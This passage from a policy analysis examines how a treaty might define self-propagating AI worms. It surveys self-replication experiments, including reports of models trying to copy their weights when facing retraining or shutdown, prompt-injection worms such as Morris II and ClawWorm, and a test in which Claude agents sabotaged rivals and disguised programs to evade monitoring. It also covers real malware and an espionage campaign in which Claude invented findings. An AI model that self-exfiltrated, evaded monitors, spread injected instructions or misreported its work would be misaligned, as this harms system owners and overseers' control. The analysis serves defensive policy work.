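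There is little evidence that agents spread on their own. The Fudan group reported some cases in 2025 in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a simulated test in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive when told it would be shut down. Neither experiment resulted in a second agent running elsewhere. A treaty on propagation should probably exclude such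 attempts, because a stolen or duplicated file doesn't spread until something runs it.

### "Copy", "itself" and "host"

Doubts about the experiments' realism matter more for estimating how likely an outbreak is than for deciding how a treaty should describe one. The table shows how each experiment complicates three words that a drafter might otherwise assume are clear.

| Experiment | "Copy" | "Itself" | "Host" |
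|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | A second running instance was enough | The same weights and harness | The copy stayed on the original computer |
| Black and colleagues | Separate tasks, with no finished copy required | Not tested as a whole | Varied by task |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Weights sometimes came from a public library, not from the parent | The same model, installed by a sub-agent | Usually two containers on one server; four rented virtual machines in the longest chain |
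| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT | A complete installation of Qwen | The acting model stayed with its provider | Containers on one server |
| Guan and colleagues | The harness, which agents sometimes rewrote | An agent whose harness and model were on different machines | Virtual machines, most of them unable to run the model |
| Zhou and Freeman, television boxes | None; the researchers installed the model | One model in fifteen parts | No single box could run the agent |
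| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | A smaller model on each device | The model that spread was not the one in charge | Emulated devices that required no password |

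## Systems in which something other than the agent spreads

Commercial agents now start other agents on remote machines as part of ordinary work. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes how Devin, an AI programming agent, can divide a customer's large task among several "managed Devins", follow their progress and combine the results. Each is "a full Devin" on its own virtual machine, with its own terminal and browser.

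This resembles self-copying more closely than some of the laboratory worms did, because the parent and its offspring are the same product. Consent separates it from a worm, as it does the office assistant's search agent, but the agents' files may not record that consent.

Some systems put much less of the agent on the new machine. Anthropic separates what it calls the "brain" of its agents, the model and harness, from the "hands", the sandboxes and tools that carry out actions. Cursor, which sells another programming agent, lets customers run an agent's tools on machines inside their own networks. An agent built like this could act on fifty machines without leaving a copy on any of them. If an intruder used such an agent, investigators might find the commands it ran on each machine, but no copy of the agent to compare with the original.

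In cloud services that add copies under load, a controller measures how busy the running copies are, then starts or stops copies to keep the load near a target. One common rule multiplies the number of copies by the actual load and divides by the target load, so four copies running at 90% of capacity, with a target of 60%, become six. The copies take no part in the decision, and the propagation tree is a star with the controller at its centre.

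Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* adds that running hundreds of agents at once requires predicting demand and keeping virtual machines ready. A machine may therefore be running before any agent needs it, so its start time doesn't indicate which agent's request put it to work. The article also calls for every agent session to inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it, with a tamper-evident record of each action. Such records could show that a series of sub-agents was authorised.

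A coordinator passes its sub-agents a task, so a treaty that covered harmful delegation would have to name the task. If each intruding agent installed a different company's agent on the next host and told it to do the same, only the task would recur. A treaty that said only "task" would also cover every managed Devin, so it would have to specify a task that includes starting further agents on hosts whose owners have not agreed. An accuser would then need either the text of the instructions, which might survive in an agent's logs, or enough similar behaviour on successive hosts to infer what the instructions were.

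### Registering offspring and counting a lineage

Two papers from 2026 differ on whether a sub-agent is a product of replication. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would link every AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. The paper uses "replicant" for any agent that another agent creates, whether it is a copy or a sub-agent with a different function. Each replicant would need its own registry entry, listed under the agent that created it.

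The organisation that deploys an agent would set limits on how many replicants the agent may create, how many levels deep delegation may go, and which models and hosts the replicants may use. Software would check each replication against those limits before allowing it. The limit on depth matters most. If every agent may create five others, two levels of delegation allow 30 descendants, while ten levels allow more than 12 million.

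Such a broad definition would outlaw managed Devins if it were used in a ban, but it does little harm in a registry, where an office sub-agent just gets an entry. A registry would also give investigators a propagation tree that the system had recorded as the agents started, and an agent missing from it would at least be suspicious.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop anyone from replicating an open-weight model on hardware outside the system. They rely partly on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Those refusals might restrain an agent that has to buy computing power, but not one that steals it, as the Toronto laboratory worm was designed to do. A government could also keep its own cyber agents off the registry, or register them and claim that registration made them lawful.

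*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that could earn money, rent their own computers and keep running after their developers had lost interest. Such an agent would treat each host as disposable. If one instance stopped, others would continue with the same keys, policies and memory, and the paper treats this lineage of instances as the thing that persists. It argues that existing technologies could be combined in this way, but it does not report a working example and says that no fully self-sovereign agent existed at the time.

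Qu and colleagues also distinguish reproduction, in which each new instance can earn, adapt and reproduce independently, from "mere scaling". A copy that a cloud controller adds under load does not count as reproduction, and neither does a search agent that finds last year's invoices and stops. Blycha and colleagues would still call the search agent a replicant. Qu and colleagues' distinction is more useful for a worm treaty because it depends on onward spread.

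By their condition, a lineage persists if new working instances appear faster than others can take them down. Suppose a lineage has 20 instances, adds six a day and loses four. After ten days it has 40. If it instead adds four a day and loses six, it has none after ten days. In practice, a larger lineage would probably add more instances each day. If each instance starts an average of 0.3 new ones a day, and defenders remove 20% of instances each day, 20 instances become more than 50 in ten days.

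A lineage that meets the condition can still die out, because defenders may remove its instances before they reproduce. At those last rates, under a standard probability model, a lineage that starts with one instance has a two-in-three chance of eventually dying out. One that starts with 20 has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of dying out.

The condition would make a poor definition of a breach, because it depends on the defenders as well as the agent. The same program could violate a treaty in a country that cleaned infected machines slowly but not in one that cleaned them quickly. The condition might work better as a threshold for an emergency call between governments. To apply it afterwards, investigators would need to know when instances started and stopped. A cloud company's billing records might contain this information, but a hacked television box probably would not.

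The test of consent also has a gap for self-sovereign agents. Such an agent can spread onto machines that a cloud company agrees to rent it, without entering any host against the owner's wishes. A treaty about break-ins should probably leave such cases to the rental contract, even though one could argue that the company never agreed to that particular use. If a lineage used rented machines to break into others, the treaty would cover it because of those attacks.

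Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that change their strategies, tools and code but keep the objective their developer gave them. To treat the successive versions as one agent, a treaty would have to name that objective. But a shared objective is weak evidence that two instances belong together, since thousands of unrelated agents may be trying to make money. Shared keys or a shared cryptocurrency wallet would be better evidence.

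A shared wallet would also let the developer cut off the lineage's funds without ever choosing a host. A treaty that exempted "centrally controlled" operations might therefore exempt this one, even though the instances directed their own spread. Basing the exemption on "central direction", defined as selecting and launching each compromise, would avoid that problem.

### Instructions that agents pass on

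An attacker can spread a prompt through agents that victims already have. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this by testing Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm, on AI email assistants in a closed environment. An email contained a prompt that made the assistant repeat the prompt in its own messages, which carried it to other assistants without moving any weights or harness. The prompt could also make the assistant disclose private information. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that the assistant sent these messages with tools it was authorised to use, so repairing a software flaw would not be enough to stop the spread.

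*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances, in tests on a private network. The attacker sent a first message and did nothing after that. The message persuaded an agent to add instructions to its own configuration file, which the platform loaded at the start of every session. One instruction made the agent carry out the attacker's commands, and another made it send the text to other agents.

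The reported success rate fell from 85% in one version of the study to 64.5% in another. The lower figure comes from 1,800 trials and is the average for four models: 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for GLM-5 and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. The higher figure is close to that for Minimax-M2.5 alone, so the rate probably fell because the study included more resistant models, not because the worm was weaker. Neither figure measures how far the worm would spread among real users, who might notice it and reset their agents.

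Agents running Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm's instructions in 65% of trials, passed them on in 55%, and carried out the harmful commands in 48%. Some agents therefore spread the worm without doing the damage. A definition that required harm on each host would leave those agents out of the propagation tree.

The test agents also shared one physical computer, each with its own configuration. If a treaty counted hops between hosts, the count would be zero, even though the text had passed from agent to agent. For this kind of worm, it makes more sense to count agents, or the accounts they use, than machines. The test of descent, which is whether the agent on A caused the agent on B to run, also needs changing because the agent on B was already running. The test could instead be whether the agent on A caused the agent on B to continue the spread.

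Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that such text could cross from one agent platform to another. They tested three open-source platforms, which they did not name because the developers were still fixing the problems. On each, a single message from an ordinary account led to a chain of three infected agents with no further human action. Another chain of three agents crossed between platforms. Zha and Wang do not report how many attempts they made, so their results show that the spread is possible but not how reliable it is.

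The worm depended on scheduled tasks. An agent saved the attacker's text in a file that it later checked for work to do. When it read the file again, the text influenced what it did next, including what it posted in a channel that other agents read. On one platform, Zha and Wang removed permissions one at a time. An agent stayed infected but could not infect others when it lost permission to send messages. Without permission to write files, it could still pass the text on, but the infection did not persist. A treaty that required something to remain on the host would not cover this last case.

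Zha and Wang describe the pattern as a write, a later read and then a risky action. An investigator with good logs could look for the same sequence, but it is hard to establish that the text caused the action. They note that no general procedure can decide whether a text affected a model's later decisions, so their proposed defence assumes that any untrusted text an agent reads has influenced it. That assumption is sensible for a defender but would be questionable as a basis for accusing a government.

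The text can also change as it spreads. Agents summarise and paraphrase what they read, so Zha and Wang optimised their messages to keep their effect after rewording. Zhang and colleagues sent some instructions as direct messages and others inside "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Chains averaged 4.8 of a possible five hops with skills and 3.0 with direct messages, which gradually weakened as agents reworded them. A ban on passing on an identical prompt would cover the packages better than the messages, and an attacker could evade it by asking each agent to use its own words.

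Yang and colleagues express this kind of spread as a formula, which they call the "Viral Agent Loop". Agent A takes in a text, P, and acts on it by writing something into a shared environment, such as a document or a message. Agent B later retrieves that material. The formula requires the retrieved material to contain P, so a paraphrase would not count if the formula is read literally.

The formula is too broad in other ways. A meeting notice satisfies it if one assistant copies the notice into a shared calendar and another assistant reads it. Yang and colleagues describe the process as recursive, but the formula covers only one step and does not require B to act on the text or pass it on. It also omits consent. A treaty would need to add all of these conditions.

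For worms made of text, the unit that spreads is the instruction, including any rewording that has the same effect. Even this definition would cover a company that told its agents to send a new security policy to every agent they worked with. The owner's consent is still the best way to separate the two cases, but it has to be consent to the instruction, because the owners of infected agents had willingly installed them and let them read messages from other people.

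A defence that Zhang and colleagues recommend could provide evidence of that consent. It would attach a cryptographic tag to each configuration file, so that the platform could reject unauthorised changes when it loaded the file. If platforms kept a record of those checks, investigators could see when an unapproved instruction first appeared. An attacker who spread text without changing a configuration file would leave no such record.

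One version of ClawWorm made infected agents fetch new orders from an address the attacker controlled. The text spread without central direction, but the attacker could direct all the infected agents from one place afterwards. A treaty should therefore apply its test of central direction to the spread itself, not to what the agents do later.

### Agents that write self-replicating programs

An agent can also stay where it is and release a program that spreads. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which Claude agents sabotaged one another with what the company calls "self-replicating malware". The researchers started three instances of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to translate the same program on a fourth machine into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed.

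Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs. They disabled rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to be another agent's work. One planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

In Anthropic's description of the test, the agents themselves did not propagate. The researchers started all three, and the agents fought over a fourth machine they could already access. Anthropic does not explain what it means by "self-replicating", and none of its examples involves malware moving from one machine to another. The malware may have restarted or duplicated itself on the shared machine, which would count as replication under Fred Cohen's formal definition but not under one that requires a second host.

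Even on one machine, a program that copies itself could be hard to distinguish from one that an agent keeps installing. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give its script a new random name with each deployment. An investigator who found several versions might assume that each had produced the next, even though the agent had installed them all.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, but its figures show how the conflicts ended, not how often the agents wrote self-replicating programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though models in the Mythos class often locked out their rivals first. The researchers had also given the agents incompatible goals, although they based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use. The result is evidence that agents may write self-replicating programs without being told to, but not that they tend to copy themselves.

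If a program like this did spread between hosts, a treaty would have to name the program itself, because a ban on self-propagating agents would not cover it if it contained no model. A ban on "AI-enabled" worms might cover it, but an accuser would have to show that an AI had written the code, which may not be clear from the code alone. Drafters could avoid that problem by covering any self-propagating program, whoever or whatever wrote it. But the treaty would then also cover conventional worms, and states that have them would be less likely to agree.

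The treaty would also have to make a state responsible for self-propagating programs that its agents release, whether or not anyone told them to. A rule against "knowingly introducing" a worm, the wording California uses, fits a person who releases one. It fits poorly when an officer tells an agent to keep a server running and the agent writes and releases a worm to do so, because the government could truthfully say that no official had chosen to release it.

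## Malware and intrusions seen in real networks

Outside laboratories, attackers have used malware that queries AI models, AI agents that break into many organisations, and worms that spread without using a model. These have mostly been separate operations so far, so a drafter can test a definition against each activity largely separately.

### Malware that consults a model

CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's computer emergency response team, describes emails that reached Ukrainian government bodies in July 2025. The sender posed as a ministry official and attached a file containing the LameHug program. LameHug sent written requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face's servers and ran the commands it returned. The program collected details about the computer, copied documents and sent them to the attackers.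 CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the hacking group APT28.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes APT28 as backed by the Russian government, and calls the group's LameHug malware the first that Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The attackers wrote the requests to the model, Qwen, in advance, and each was for commands to do a specific job, such as copying the documents in certain folders. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) says the model generated commands "in real time", which may suggest more independence than it had. LameHug used a hosted copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, so a treaty that treated open-weight and hosted models differently would have to go by how an attacker ran the model.

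Neither CERT-UA nor Google Threat Intelligence Group describes LameHug as spreading itself. But the attackers sent their emails from an account they had broken into, and an email worm also sends itself from its victims' accounts, so an investigator would have to find out whether the program or a person sent the messages.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, comes closer to being a worm. It tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, and it prompts Gemini, Google's hosted model, to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour and instructed the model to keep the code that would let the next version do the same.

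The program was unfinished. In samples that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, the author had switched off the function that replaced the old code, and the program had shown no ability to break into a device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

A copy on a removable drive completes a hop only when something runs it on the next machine. If a person has to open the file, a finished PROMPTFLUX could meet GovAI's definition of a worm but not one that requires spread "without human action". Google says that Gemini rewrites the code, but not that it chooses where the copies go. A ban on "AI-enabled" worms would therefore probably cover PROMPTFLUX, but a ban on worms that choose their methods as they spread might not.

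The author put a Gemini access key in the program's code and told the model to keep it in each rewrite. The shared key could help investigators link versions that no longer looked alike. It also gave Google a way to stop the rewriting, but apparently not the copying, which doesn't seem to have needed the model.

Even specialists can misjudge a file when they don't know its history. In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported on PromptLock, a program submitted to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment). According to Infosecurity Magazine, PromptLock used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write malicious scripts as it ran, and ESET had not seen it in any attack.

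ESET then learned that PromptLock was a prototype by academics at New York University, as The Hacker News (2025) reported in an update. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says that ESET had initially mistaken the program for an active threat. No one could tell from the file alone who had written it, whether anyone had used it in an attack, or whether the owners of the test machines had consented to the tests. If a treaty had banned possession of such files, a university could have been accused of a breach.

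QUIETVAULT, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in real operations, steals programmers' credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the infected machine to search for more. If a worm did this on every machine it infected, each copy could run on a different victim's AI subscription. The AI provider would have no attacker's account to close, and the worm's requests might look like an ordinary customer's.

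### A campaign directed from one place

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

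The group had built software that used Claude to divide each attack into small jobs for sub-agents, such as scanning for flaws or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

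This automation let the group pursue several organisations at once without self-propagation. At its peak, the software carried out several operations a second, so it did not need copies on the victims' machines. The model stayed on its provider's computers, and the sub-agents worked through tools that the operators controlled. Anthropic does not describe any agent installing itself on a victim's host.

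Because the operation was centrally directed, Anthropic could also disrupt it by banning the group's accounts. But the company found signs that the group had already passed some of its access to other teams. Cutting off the server or account behind a campaign stops new break-ins from that source but may leave earlier intruders in place.

People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Between those decisions, Claude worked out which passwords opened which systems, and Anthropic describes Claude's movement inside networks as "self-directed targeting". The word "target" therefore covers both the organisations, which people chose, and the machines, many of which Claude chose.

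A definition based on whether a person selected each host could count part of this campaign as self-propagation, even though no agent moved. Drafters who mean a machine should write "host", because a definition based only on whether a person selected the "target" could exempt a worm whose operator named one company and left the rest to the program.

Anthropic could reconstruct these decisions because it had records of how the group used Claude. It could not see the use of other companies' models, and its report includes no traces from victims' machines that outsiders could compare with its account. A victim with only its own logs might not have been able to tell the campaign from a worm.

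The agent's own notes would be imperfect evidence. Claude documented the attacks as it went, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied on such notes could add an uncompromised host to the propagation tree.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working had since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. In the cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, AI agents carried out much of the scouting, break-ins and theft, while people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

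One Russian espionage group used agents to test whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. The code changed repeatedly with little human involvement, as PROMPTFLUX's code was apparently meant to. But the agents rewrote the malware for the operators, who delivered it from their own servers. Differences between the files on two hosts are therefore poor evidence that one host infected the other.

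In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers apparently didn't need to run anything on the customers' own machines, so a count of victims would wrongly suggest a large outbreak.

Attackers also stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would presumably show those attacks under the victim's account. If investigators drew a propagation tree from these records, the victim would appear to have caused the later break-ins, even if none of its machines had taken part. A treaty should therefore not assume that an account's owner directed the agents that used it.

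### A worm spread by software updates

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 on npm, a public library of ready-made code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found a key that let the programmer publish on npm, it added itself to the programmer's other packages and published new versions, which could infect anyone who installed them. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages, but a second version of the worm appeared in November.

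The worm did not use an AI model to direct its spread. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write part of the first version. They based this on the comments and emojis in one script, which is weak evidence for an accusation.

It is also hard to say who or what chose the targets. The stolen key determined which packages carried the worm, but other programmers infected their own machines by installing those packages, sometimes through automatic updates, so nobody had to select the next host. A definition that required each copy to choose its target might miss Shai-Hulud, whereas GovAI's definition would cover it because the attacker did not compromise each machine separately.

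A requirement that the program exploit a software flaw would cause a similar problem. According to GovAI, the main obstacle to building worms like WannaCry is the need for "elite exploits", which attack flaws in widely used software and give an intruder extensive control without any action by the user. Shai-Hulud spread without such an exploit by using stolen keys and people's trust in familiar packages.

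The owners of the infected machines had agreed to install the packages, so an exemption for any update "authorised by the owner" could cover the worm. The Wassenaar exemption avoids this problem because it does not cover updates that result in intrusion software. A worm treaty could instead specify that consent to install a package does not include consent to hidden functions that spread it to other machines.

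Shai-Hulud depended on the npm registry, and GitHub, which owns npm, removed infected packages from it. These removals also complicate the argument that a worm is dangerous because no one can stop it, although they would not clean machines that had already installed the packages. If a treaty exempted any program that someone could shut down, a worm's operator might claim that npm's controls were enough. The exemption would have to require a way to stop the copies already running.

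Later versions combined self-propagation with direct intrusion. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, traced a wave on 11 May 2026 to TeamPCP, a group that hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of web-development tools. The worm soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* reports that this variant spreads autonomously, steals publishing keys and installs backdoors.

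An attacker might cite the first, deliberate break-in as evidence that the whole operation was centrally directed. A treaty could rule out this defense by applying its test to each hop separately, so that later hops could count as self-propagation even if a person carried out the first.

A day after the May attack, copies of what appeared to be the worm's source code were available on GitHub. In June, Salivio (2026) reported in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* that the worm had become a tool for multiple attackers. By then, the campaign had affected more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, a similar library for Python, across about 404 malicious versions. Together, those packages were downloaded more than 518 million times a week, though that figure does not measure how many machines were infected.

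Once the worm's code was public, unrelated attackers could release it. If a treaty let states attribute attacks by the resemblance between worms, they might therefore blame one group for another's attack.

NCC Group called Mini Shai-Hulud the "fourth generation" of the worm, meaning its fourth major version. Security firms also use "generation" to count a worm's hops, and they will probably keep using both senses, so a treaty that counted generations would have to define the word.

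### A worm that repaired computers

Welchia, also known as Nachi, is a test case for whether a treaty should exempt worms released with good intentions. The Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows in August 2003. Welchia appeared about a week later and entered computers through the same flaw and others. It removed Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and looked for more machines to infect. Its author had also programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

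The worm still disrupted some networks, because its search for new machines produced enough traffic to slow or block them. Air Canada had trouble checking in passengers, and the US State Department temporarily lost the use of a system for checking visa applicants.

Some people might favour exempting worms that install patches, because they could protect machines whose owners never install them. A self-spreading patch might also keep pace with a harmful worm when technicians could not. If an AI worm could find new flaws as it spread, governments might feel more pressure to release a defensive one.

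But the owners had not agreed to Welchia's changes, and its author could not know what each computer was doing when the worm restarted it. An exemption for good intentions would also be easy to abuse. A government could release a worm that repaired one flaw while it copied documents or installed a backdoor, and claim the repair was its purpose.

Welchia's built-in deletion date also did not prevent the disruption in its first weeks, so a stopping date alone would not justify an exemption.

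Governments can repair machines remotely without releasing a worm. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI deleted the PlugX malware from more than 4,000 computers in the United States under court orders, sending the commands through a server. The owners had not consented in advance, which raises legal questions, but the FBI could limit the operation to particular machines and stop sending commands if something went wrong. A treaty might reasonably reduce the penalty for releasing a worm with good intentions, but its definition should still cover that worm.

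### The search for an AI worm outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. PROMPTFLUX is the only program in the table that both used a model and tried to spread, and Google found it only in development or testing.

| Case | What spread | Who or what chose the targets | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
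| LameHug, July 2025 | Nothing by itself, as far as is known; attackers emailed the program | The attackers | Hugging Face's servers |
| PROMPTFLUX, June 2025 | The program tried to copy itself to drives and shared folders | Apparently its fixed code | Google's servers |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | Nothing reported | No real targets; it was a research prototype | On any computer set up to run the open-weight model |
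| Campaign using Claude, September 2025 | Commands and stolen access, under central direction | People chose organisations; Claude chose many hosts | On the provider's computers |
| Shai-Hulud and its successors, from September 2025 | The worm, inside software packages | Stolen keys determined the packages; programmers installed them | No model directed the spread |
| Welchia, August 2003 | The worm | Its fixed code | No model |

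In the autumn, researchers were still describing some kinds of AI worm as a future risk. In October, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zhou and Freeman's findings about small models on household devices as a warning, not an outbreak. A worm that used a hosted model, however, would not depend on improvements in small models.

No such worm has appeared, perhaps partly because suitable flaws are hard to find. The median expert in GovAI's survey expected that AI would not help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months until 2031. The median for forecasters with strong records was 2029. GovAI now considers both dates conservative, because models became much better in 2026 at exploiting flaws. The difficulty of finding flaws also doesn't fully explain the absence of such a worm, since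 Shai-Hulud spread without an elite exploit.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it may seem. AI companies can look for misuse of the models they host, but a worm that ran an open-weight model on infected machines might never contact those companies' systems. Its victims would have to discover it, and they might record it as an ordinary worm if they found the program that spread but not the model that directed it.

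A malicious version could also be harder to recognise than the laboratory worms. The Hacker News (2026) notes that an attacker could disguise the Toronto team's worm as another program, encrypt parts of it and clean up the logs it left behind.

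## What investigators could establish after past outbreaks

Investigators who did find an AI worm would have several separate questions to answer, and evidence that settles one may not help with the others:

- Did something run on a new host?
- Did that host cause further compromises?
- Who or what chose each target?
- Did the host's owner consent?
- What was the purpose?

In the three-host office, for example, finding a program running on host B doesn't show that B compromised host C, and even a proven link between B and C wouldn't show who or what chose C. A definition can leave aside the separate question of which state was responsible.

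Researchers have reconstructed some past outbreaks in detail, but each time they relied on a feature of the worm that its author could have left out.

### Witty: tracing a worm through its random numbers

The Witty worm appeared on 19 March 2004 and infected more than 12,000 hosts in 75 minutes. It exploited a flaw in products from the security firm ISS. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random internet addresses, tried to overwrite part of a disk, and then repeated the process.

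*Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) traced a worm's spread using two network telescopes, which record traffic sent to addresses that hardly anyone uses. Each telescope covered 1/256 of all internet addresses, so on average it would receive about one in every 256 packets (small units of data) that an infected machine sent.

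A sample like that normally gives only totals, but Witty's random numbers were predictable. To get the next number, the worm multiplied the last one by 214,013, added 2,531,011 and kept the remainder after dividing by 2³². Each packet's destination revealed the first half of each of three successive numbers. The missing half of the first number had 65,536 possible values, and only one of them produced the other two. From a single packet, the researchers could work out where a machine was in its sequence and calculate the packets the telescopes had missed.

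The worm complicated this by starting a new sequence whenever it opened a disk. It used the number of milliseconds since the machine had last started up as the new starting number. If a machine began two sequences a minute apart, their starting numbers had to differ by about 60,000, which let the researchers pick the right ones from hundreds or thousands of candidates.

To find what had infected a machine, investigators noted when that machine first appeared and checked which other infected machines had sent a packet to its address in the previous ten seconds. The worm was sending about 4 million packets a second to more than 4 billion addresses, so the chance that two machines had tried the same address in that time was only about 1%. A match was therefore good evidence that the sender had infected the machine, which gave one link in the propagation tree.

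One machine didn't follow the sequence. It sent packets of a fixed size to a narrow set of addresses, and it appeared near the very start of the outbreak. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the machine was running a separate launching tool and that the attacker had used it to release the worm. They gave law enforcement the machine's address, which belonged to a European internet provider.

They also found that Witty's targets were chosen in two ways. Of 135 infected machines at a US military site, 110 appeared within ten seconds of the release, much too soon for a random search to have found them. The attacker had probably given the launching tool a list of vulnerable machines, and the worm's random numbers determined the later targets. The telescopes couldn't show why the attacker picked that site. The researchers suspected an insider at ISS, but this was speculation.

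The reconstruction had gaps. Kumar and colleagues identified likely links between machines but left an extensive family tree of the outbreak for later work. One telescope lost about 30% of the traffic because its connection filled up. A stronger random number generator would have made the method much harder to use. The attacker could also have hidden the launching machine behind a chain of compromised ones.

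The researchers expected worm writers to keep using simple generators, partly because they had often made mistakes even with those. That expectation may not hold for AI agents, which can use ready-made software. The Toronto laboratory worm also looked for targets on the local network, and a telescope that monitors unused public addresses would record nothing from a worm that stayed inside one company.

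### Stuxnet: a record inside the worm

Stuxnet was a worm designed to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in mid-2010, at least a year after its release. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the worm added an entry to a list it carried each time it infected a computer. The entry recorded the time and the names of the computer and its network, and in later versions the computer's internet address. A copy from the end of a chain of infections therefore listed every computer in that chain, back to the first.

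By February 2011 Symantec had 3,280 different samples of Stuxnet, including some from six other companies, according to its *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*. Lists inside the samples recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which Symantec traced to ten initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran.

Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* later named the organisations, except for one that it narrowed to two possible companies. It also traced the worm from one organisation to another. On 24 April 2010, Stuxnet spread from Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan, to a network that probably belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker. By July, that branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

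This is about the best evidence of onward spread available, but it covered only part of the outbreak. Symantec also monitored traffic to the worm's command servers and counted about 100,000 infected hosts by late September 2010, roughly eight times the number of infections recorded in the samples. That count still missed computers that couldn't reach the servers. Reports of new infections from Iran stopped in August, probably because Iran had blocked the connections. A government can therefore remove infected machines from such a count by blocking their connections, even if the machines remain infected.

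The missing samples also distorted the propagation tree. Most of its branches were chains in which each host infected only one other. This was partly because the worm's code limited its spread, since a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after the third infection, but Symantec thought the shortage of samples mattered more. If host B infected five machines but investigators recovered a sample from only one, the tree would show B infecting only one.

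The recorded times were also not fully reliable, because some computers' clocks may have been wrong. Symantec dates the infection of the fourth company to 19 July 2009, while Kaspersky dates it to 7 July.

A worm's author could also fill such a list with false entries. Another value in Stuxnet's code looked like a date of some significance in Iranian history, but Symantec cautioned readers not to draw conclusions from it about who was responsible, because attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else. Thousands of samples collected by several firms would be harder to fake consistently than one file from an accusing government.

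Stuxnet's attackers evidently chose the first organisations to infect, and its code largely determined where it went next. The worm could receive commands from a server, but its developers built in everything it needed for the sabotage because the target computers probably had no internet connection. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an earlier version that spread on removable drives and in infected project files that people shared, for example by email. Those people helped the worm spread without choosing to, so evidence that a person was involved in moving it to a new computer doesn't prove that anyone directed the move.

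Stuxnet's general purpose is fairly clear from its code, which checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before interfering with it. Its developers also set the worm to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012. Even so, Kaspersky wrote in 2014 that nobody knew for certain which facility the attackers had originally meant to hit.

### WannaCry and NotPetya: automatic spread, disputed limits

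WannaCry's code left little doubt that the worm, which spread in May 2017, was self-propagating. An infected machine searched for others with the same Windows flaw and broke into them without further help from the attacker. Investigators had more difficulty establishing how far the worm had spread and whether its creators had meant to limit its spread.

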